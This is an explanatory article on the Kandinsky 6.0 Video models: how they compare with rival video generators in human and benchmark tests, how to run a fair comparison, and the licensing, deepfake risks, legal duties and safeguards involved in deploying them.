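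Against LTX 2.5, Pro did best when it started from text. People preferred its picture and speech and found that it solved the whole task better. With a starting image, Pro was still better in visual quality, movement, camera motion and speech, but the two were about equal on artifacts, adherence to the visual prompt and the whole task. LTX 2.5 had better overall sound in both modes. Pro's speech can be preferred despite its higher word error rate because the speech question also covered naturalness, articulation and visible lip movements.

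Google's Veo 3.1 Fast is better at following detailed instructions. In both modes, it led significantly on the visual prompt, the requested sounds, synchronization, audio quality and the whole task. Pro produced fewer artifacts and handled camera motion better. With a starting image, it also led significantly in visual quality and in preserving the image. For animating a product photograph without changing the product, Pro's strengths may matter more than Veo's lead on the whole task.

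MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, beat Pro on most criteria in both modes. Its significant advantages were in picture, movement, sound and the task as a whole. The developers report no lead for Pro on any criterion. Many comparisons of speech and synchronization ended in ties, partly because these questions applied to only some of the prompts.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had a significantly better picture than Pro on four criteria, and it also preserved the starting image better when given one. People clearly preferred Pro's speech in both modes, although the developers don't say whether this lead is statistically significant. Pro is therefore more attractive for a close-up of someone talking than for a silent landscape. The developers don't say in their text which model handled the whole task better, so we can't tell from it whether Pro's speech makes up for its weaker picture.

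The comparisons with the five rivals involve about 105 questions, as each rival is compared on ten questions for clips made from text and eleven for clips made from a starting image. If all the models were equally good and the developers used a 5% significance level, about five differences would look significant by chance. Broad patterns such as H3's lead are too consistent to be explained this way, but isolated results deserve more caution.

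### Why people and the benchmark disagree on synchronization

Pro has a much better desync score than LTX 2.5 (0.396 against 0.521) and a better lip-sync score. But people who had a preference tended to find LTX 2.5 better synchronized.

One possible reason is that Pro's training favoured the benchmark's measures. The developers filtered the training clips by lip-sync and desync, and used similar measures as rewards, along with Audiobox and the text-to-sound network CLAP. Pro beats LTX 2.5 on all four of these. On the other nine VABench measures, it wins six and loses three. This pattern would be expected if training had raised some scores more than the underlying quality, but thirteen measures are too few to show that it did. Word error rate doesn't fit the pattern, because training rewarded correct words and Pro still did worse than LTX 2.5.

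An accurate desync score can also miss part of what people notice. Sharma and Tapadiya tested several synchronization measures in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026). They damaged 75 real, well-synchronized clips in controlled ways and checked whether each score got worse as the damage increased. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of all pairs that two rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

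Synchformer, the network used to compute desync, reached $\tau=0.84$ when the sound was shifted in time, which means it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. When fragments of the clip were in the wrong order, it reached only 0.27, or about 64%. It also distinguished two similar versions of MMAudio more reliably than the other measures did. These results suggest that Pro's lead on desync reflects a real difference in estimated time offsets, but people may have been reacting to other faults.

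The same network agreed poorly with PEAVS, an automatic score designed to imitate human ratings of synchronization. Their $\tau$ was only 0.07, which means they put about 54% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. In *PEAVS*, Goncalves, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trained the score on human ratings of more than 100 hours of material. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for sets of clips but only 0.54 for single clips. Sharma and Tapadiya therefore caution that weak agreement with PEAVS does not necessarily mean weak agreement with people.

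VABench's alignment mark provides a hint of the same conclusion. It partly measures timing, comes from the general model and wasn't among Kandinsky's rewards. LTX 2.5 scores 4.527 on it to Kandinsky's 4.329, a large gap given that only 0.27 separated the best and worst of the nine systems in the original test. Desync and alignment also ranked systems differently in that test. Wan 2.5 had the best desync score but a lower alignment mark than Sora 2, which had the worst desync score. Alignment also covers meaning, so LTX 2.5 could have earned its higher mark without better timing.

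Averages can produce a disagreement of this kind even when every measurement is correct. Suppose that model A is 0.4 seconds out of sync in all of ten clips. Model B is only 0.1 seconds out in seven clips but 1.5 seconds out in three. Their average offsets are

$$\frac{10\times0.4}{10}=0.40,\qquad \frac{7\times0.1+3\times1.5}{10}=0.52$$

Model A has the better average, but a viewer comparing the clips in pairs would prefer model B seven times out of ten. These averages are close to the real scores of Pro and LTX 2.5, but the developers did not publish the distribution of offsets, so it isn't known whether those two models differ in this way.

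LTX 2.5's lead on synchronization could also be due to chance. The developers don't describe it as significant, and they mention a large share of ties. People may also have judged clips from different prompts than those in VABench.

People found Pro's speech clips better synchronized after reinforcement learning than before, so that stage brought at least some real improvement. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that Pro merely learned to raise its scores without improving synchronization. Measuring the effect of the overlap would require training another version without the synchronization rewards, then comparing both versions using human judges and a measure unrelated to the training.

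For someone choosing between the models, the human comparisons should count for more than the desync score. Evaluators saw and heard finished clips, and their judgments weren't part of the reinforcement learning rewards. According to the developers' text, they did not favour Pro over any of the five rivals on synchronization. Pro's desync score is good evidence that its timing has improved, but weak evidence that it is the best-synchronized model.

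### Independent tests and newer rivals

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent test of Kandinsky 6.0 Video. The developers chose the competing models, organized the human comparisons and ran VABench themselves. Blinding protects against annotators who favour a brand, but the prompts or settings chosen could still suit one model better. An outside group could repeat much of the work because the weights are public.

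Public video arenas would be a natural place for such a test. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* describes the one run by Artificial Analysis as a blind, head-to-head test in which viewers choose between clips. Such arenas turn many votes into a rating for each model, often on the Elo scale. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

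The same article gives LM Arena text-to-video ratings of 1,371 for Veo 3.1 and 1,362 for Grok Imagine, xAI's video model. With a nine-point lead, Veo should win only about 51.3% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok Imagine above Veo 3.1 in the same category at the time. If Kandinsky appears on one of these leaderboards, its rank will be easier to interpret alongside the rating gaps and results from another arena.

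Individual reviewers can find faults that don't show up in a score. In *AI video supertest*, a comparison of 15 video models, dantaylorwatt asked for an animated character that burps and says a greeting. Wan 2.6 produced both sounds, but they came from two different mouths. A measure of time offset could miss this error because each sound might come at the right moment. However, a single prompt can't establish which model is generally better.

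The same review includes Kling 3.0, which is newer than the Kling 2.6 that Kandinsky's developers chose for their comparison. The reviewer found that Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 both met all the key requirements of the burping scene, but narrowly preferred Kling. Pro's near tie with Kling 2.6 therefore doesn't show that it can match the newer Kling. Similarly, the comparison with Veo 3.1 Fast doesn't directly show how Kandinsky would do against the full Veo 3.1.

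Kandinsky has changed too. The results above apply to the open weights and not to version 6.5, whose presentation CNews reported in November.

### Running your own comparison

A reader choosing between two models can use most of the developers' method and improve it mainly by using prompts that represent the intended work. For a shop that needs spoken product clips, half the prompts might contain a line of dialogue and the other half a product with ordinary sound effects. Writing all the prompts before generating anything helps keep early results from influencing the choice of prompts.

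For 200 comparisons, using 200 different prompts with one clip per model is better than using 20 prompts with ten clips per model. Clips from the same prompt tend to share the same difficulties, so they provide less information about how the models handle other scenes. Each model should receive the same content in the format it requires, which for Kandinsky includes the speech and sound markers. The comparison should use the first clip from every prompt, including failures. If one model's clip is chosen as the best of several attempts, the other's should be chosen from the same number of attempts.

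A home computer with an RTX 4090 can generate 200 SD clips in about 13 hours with distilled Pro, or in less than four with distilled Lite. Generating the rival's clips takes additional time or money.

A fair comparison uses five-second clips from both models, shown at the same size and played at the same loudness, because a louder soundtrack can seem better. The files have neutral names, and visible logos are removed if the service's terms allow it. If the work requires Full HD, the comparison uses the upscaled versions.

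Someone other than the judges should prepare the clips. A script can randomly choose which model appears on the left for each prompt, and the preparer should hide the record of which model made which clip until the judging ends. Three judges per pair allow a majority vote, and a pair that gets one vote each for left, right and tie counts as a tie. It also helps to show about 20 pairs a second time with the sides swapped. If the judges often change their minds, the difference between the models is probably small or the question unclear.

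Five questions are enough for most purposes. With the sound off, raters can judge which clip looks better and which follows the visual description more closely. With the sound on, they can judge which has better speech, which is better synchronized, and which they would use. It helps to choose the most important question in advance, because asking more questions makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent questions, each tested at the 5% level, and two equally good models, the chance of at least one apparently significant difference is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

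Suppose the 200 comparisons on the main question give model A 80 wins, 60 losses and 60 ties. Counting ties as half, its share is

$$p=\frac{80+60/2}{200}=0.55$$

To estimate the uncertainty, let $w$ be the proportion of wins and $l$ the proportion of losses, here 0.4 and 0.3. The standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary between repeated tests, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{4n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7-0.01}{800}}\approx0.029$$

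The approximate 95% interval is $0.55\pm1.96\times0.029$, or 49% to 61%. It includes 50%, so the two models could be equally good, even though A won 20 more comparisons. With the same number of ties, A would need about 82 wins against 58 losses for a statistically significant lead.

The uncertainty is larger when there are no ties. With 200 decided comparisons between two equally good models, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way, so a model needs to win roughly 57% of them for its lead to be significant. If only 50 of the prompts contain speech, the margin for the speech question doubles to 14 points, because halving a margin takes four times as many comparisons.

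A smaller test can still find large differences. With 30 decided comparisons, a result of 21 to 9 is just significant at the 5% level, but 18 to 12 is not. When the result isn't significant, price, speed or the ability to run the model locally is a better reason to choose.

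## Publishing and deploying the model: licence, misuse and labelling

A company that builds Kandinsky into its own product takes on most of the responsibility for what people make with it. Sber attaches almost no conditions to the models, and the developers leave moderation and labelling to whoever runs them.

### What the licence permits

The MIT licence, which programmers have used for decades, allows anyone to use, copy, change, distribute and sell the licensed material, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It excludes any warranty or liability. A shop could fine-tune Pro on its own footage, sell access to the result and keep the new weights secret, without paying Sber.

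*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* lists the weights, the source code and the diffusers integration as released. The list doesn't include the training data, so outsiders can change the models but can't retrain them from scratch or search the training clips for their own footage. It is unclear whether the release includes the training code, because "source code" could mean only the programs that generate clips. Anyone planning to fine-tune a model would need to check the repository for training scripts.

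The licence also covers only what Sber has the right to license, and several parts of the system come from other companies. Tencent, for example, made the video autoencoder, and the licence it published with HunyuanVideo in December 2024 excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A company in any of these places should check which terms apply to the autoencoder in the Kandinsky download before selling a service that depends on it.

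### "Without restrictions"

Anton Frolov, the senior vice president in charge of generative AI at Sberbank, said in the October announcement that developers get the model free and "without restrictions", CNews reported. That is a fair description of the licence. However, the developers end their technical report with a list of uses they discourage. They don't want people to:

- depict real people without their consent;
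- imitate someone's voice or appearance in order to deceive;
- sexualize minors or make intimate images of people who haven't agreed to them;
- promote violence, hatred or discrimination;
- infringe intellectual property.

They also ask users to label clips as synthetic and follow the law, and ask developers of public services to add safeguards such as content moderation.

None of these requests is a condition of the MIT licence, so a person who ignores them doesn't lose the right to use the models. Other developers have put such rules in the licence itself, as with the first Stable Diffusion image models. The owner can then take legal action against a company that breaks the rules, but this is little help against an anonymous fraudster. Laws against fraud and abuse apply under either kind of licence.

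Some uses that Sber advertises also fit poorly with the developers' list. In the text that VSE42.RU printed, Sber suggests that teachers make a portrait of a historical figure speak, and that users animate a frame from a film. A historical figure can't consent, and a studio usually owns the rights to the film. The classroom clip is probably harmless if the pupils know that someone invented the words, but it could mislead people who find it online without that explanation.

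### Which safeguards exist

Sber mentions no content filter, visible mark or hidden watermark for GigaChat in that announcement. This is weak evidence that the service has none, because companies rarely advertise restrictions on their products. A user can easily check a downloaded clip for a visible mark, but finding a hidden watermark usually requires a detector made for it.

The developers' list of released parts for the open models includes no watermarking tool or safety checker (a program that blocks unsuitable output). Their report also has no section on safety testing. In the acknowledgements, they thank a "Model Risk Management Team" without saying what it examined. Deployers should therefore assume that the downloaded model will attempt any request until their own tests show otherwise.

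A filter in the open code would offer only limited protection, since anyone running the code could remove it. A default watermark could also be removed, but it would still be useful because many people who share a misleading clip don't mean to deceive anyone and would have no reason to remove the mark.

### Why a speaking photograph is riskier than a silent one

The previous version of Kandinsky could animate a photograph of a real person, but without speech. Making the person speak required a separate voice track and a lip-sync program. Version 6.0 needs only a photograph and a written line to generate a video of the person speaking. The lips move in time with the words, which many viewers take as a sign that a recording is real.

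The qualities that make the model useful, such as its fidelity to the starting image and its lip-sync, also make an imitation more convincing.

Kandinsky 6.0 takes no voice sample, so the person in the clip speaks with an invented voice. Relatives or colleagues may notice, but strangers who know only the face are easier to fool. Ten words are enough for a false endorsement or a made-up admission, and a short clip gives viewers little time to spot mistakes.

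Dinkelaker reported that version 6.5 can combine people from separate photographs in one scene. A user could therefore show two people at a meeting that never took place. But the model runs only on Sber's service, where Sber can refuse requests, add marks or close accounts. Sber has no such control over copies of the open models.

### Kandinsky Avatar and voice cloning

On 3 November 2026, Sber released Kandinsky Avatar 1.0, a family of models that make a person in a photograph speak along with a recording. The clips last up to a minute, twelve times as long as those of Kandinsky 6.0. According to iXBT.com's *Оживить фото и заставить говорить* (2026), the code and weights are under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Sber suggests uses such as online courses, virtual assistants, games and translated videos.

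*Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (Semenov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same models, since its project page has "Kandinsky Avatar" in the address and the report compares its model with the same three rivals. On 80 Russian test cases, raters preferred the Kandinsky model's synchronization of speech and video in 54% to 62% of judgments, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 4% to 15%.

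The tests are relevant to impersonation because they show that the model can animate people who weren't in its training data. The developers had used face recognition to remove everyone in the test clips from that data. Some of the test pictures also looked like amateur photos, so the subject doesn't have to be famous or have hours of studio footage.

Semenov and colleagues state that they trained on publicly posted videos of real people. They don't distribute the videos or their web addresses. About half of the 1.17 million clips come from a public dataset, so people can check whether that dataset includes their video, but not whether the developers kept it for training. The report's ethics statement is nearly the same as the one in the Kandinsky 6.0 report.

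iXBT.com notes that Avatar neither synthesizes nor copies a voice. This separates it from voice cloning, but it doesn't prevent impersonation, because the recording can come from an actor or from another program. The Kandinsky team has also worked on voice cloning itself. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, extended two models of the same type as Kandinsky 6.0 to imitate a speaker from a short recording. The smaller one has the same number of blocks and the same token widths as Kandinsky 6.0 Lite, so the method would probably work with the open weights too.

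To measure the likeness, they used three networks that recognize speakers. Each network converts a recording into a row of numbers. If the real voice gives $a$ and the imitation gives $b$, the similarity is

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two rows point in exactly the same direction. The table compares the larger model with the best of the five rival systems on each network:

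| Network | Larger Kandinsky model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.766 | 0.695 |
| WavLM-SV | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| Resemblyzer | 0.866 | 0.854 |

The lead is clear on one network and small on the other two. Part of the lead may come from the room and the microphone, because the model also imitates the recording's acoustics. Its word error rate is higher, at 5.8%, compared with about 1% for the four rivals that generate only speech. Mikheev and colleagues tested it on studio-quality recordings of 30 native English speakers and didn't ask listeners whether they could tell the imitation from the real person. The results therefore show that the method works, but not how often it would deceive someone on the phone or in Russian.

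The main text of the paper does not announce that the cloning weights are available, nor does it discuss consent or misuse. The released Kandinsky 6.0 has no voice-cloning mode, although its developers cite the paper as an example of how such models can be extended.

### For and against open weights

Frolov argues for open release on the grounds that anyone can build a service on the model. The developers add that the code of systems such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 is unavailable, which makes it hard for others to reproduce results and continue the research. Open weights also help with privacy, because a company can animate its customers' photographs on its own computers without sending them to a bank. Researchers who build deepfake detectors can use the model to generate as many examples as they need.

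David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that open models are uniquely dangerous because bad actors can remove their safety features and use them for disinformation, fraud and deepfake pornography. Kandinsky's developers acknowledge most of these dangers in their ethics statement. Sber also can't recall the model once people have downloaded it. If it discovers a serious form of abuse, it can change GigaChat within hours, but downloaded copies of Kandinsky will keep working as before.

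The strength of this objection depends on what Kandinsky adds to existing tools. Open models such as Ovi and LTX-2 could already generate speaking characters, so withholding Kandinsky 6.0 would not have kept the technique from people willing to use a foreign model. The release adds more for Russian speakers, who can write prompts in their own language. Avatar probably adds even more, because it allows longer clips and about a quarter of its training clips contain Russian speech.

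The argument for openness is therefore stronger for Kandinsky 6.0 than for Avatar. For both models, Sber could have published tests of how readily they produce abusive clips, and released a watermark with a tool to detect it. Neither measure would have limited legitimate use.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. A company that builds its own app on Kandinsky will often be both. The Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

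Providers must mark synthetic video and sound in a format that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Kandinsky 6.0 came out in October, so a service launched with it had no grace period.

Deployers must tell viewers when a clip is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A photograph of a real politician animated to speak would usually count, but a cartoon dog detective would not. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice is enough. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

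Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is part of an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It clearly covers an app built on Kandinsky to undress people in photographs. The operator of a general video service should read the wording in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 before offering to animate any uploaded photograph without a filter.

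### Russian rules and sanctions

In Russia, Article 152.1 of the Civil Code generally requires a person's consent before anyone publishes or uses their image. After the person's death, the right to consent passes to their children and surviving spouse, or to their parents if there are none. This requirement can affect the family photographs that Sber suggests animating, but it rarely affects eighteenth-century portraits.

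Online advertisements need their own label, whether or not AI made them. For example, the copy of Sber's announcement on VSE42.RU carries the word "advertising", the advertiser's name and an identification code. Russian lawmakers have also proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated video. Deployers should check which rules are in force at launch, because a bill can change or become law at short notice.

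Sanctions can restrict the use of Kandinsky abroad even though the licence permits it. In 2022 the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom froze Sberbank's assets. EU law also forbids making money or economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to a bank on its sanctions list. A free download sends Sberbank no money, so it is less likely to cause trouble than a paid GigaChat account, a support contract or a partnership. But US rules also cover services, and contributing improvements to the code might count as one. A company outside Russia should check the current lists and get legal advice before building a product on the models. Its bank or customers may also object to software from Sber, even where using it is legal.

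### A checklist for deployers

1. List every component in the product, including the autoencoders and text encoders, and keep a copy of each licence.
2. Screen the prompt, the uploaded picture and the finished clip. A harmless prompt can accompany an abusive picture. In Kandinsky's format, the words to be spoken stand between markers, so a filter can check them before generation starts.
3. Ask users to confirm that they have permission from anyone recognizable in a picture, and give people an easy way to report a clip of themselves.
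4. Mark both the picture and the sound, because someone may reuse the soundtrack alone. Add the marks after upscaling and editing, which could damage them.
5. Upload a marked clip to the main video platforms, download it and check that the marks are still readable. Platforms often remove information stored alongside the video.
6. Put a visible notice on realistic clips of real people, and show it from the first frame.
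7. Record which model version and account produced each clip, so that staff can trace a complaint. Photographs and voices are personal data, so set a date for deleting them.
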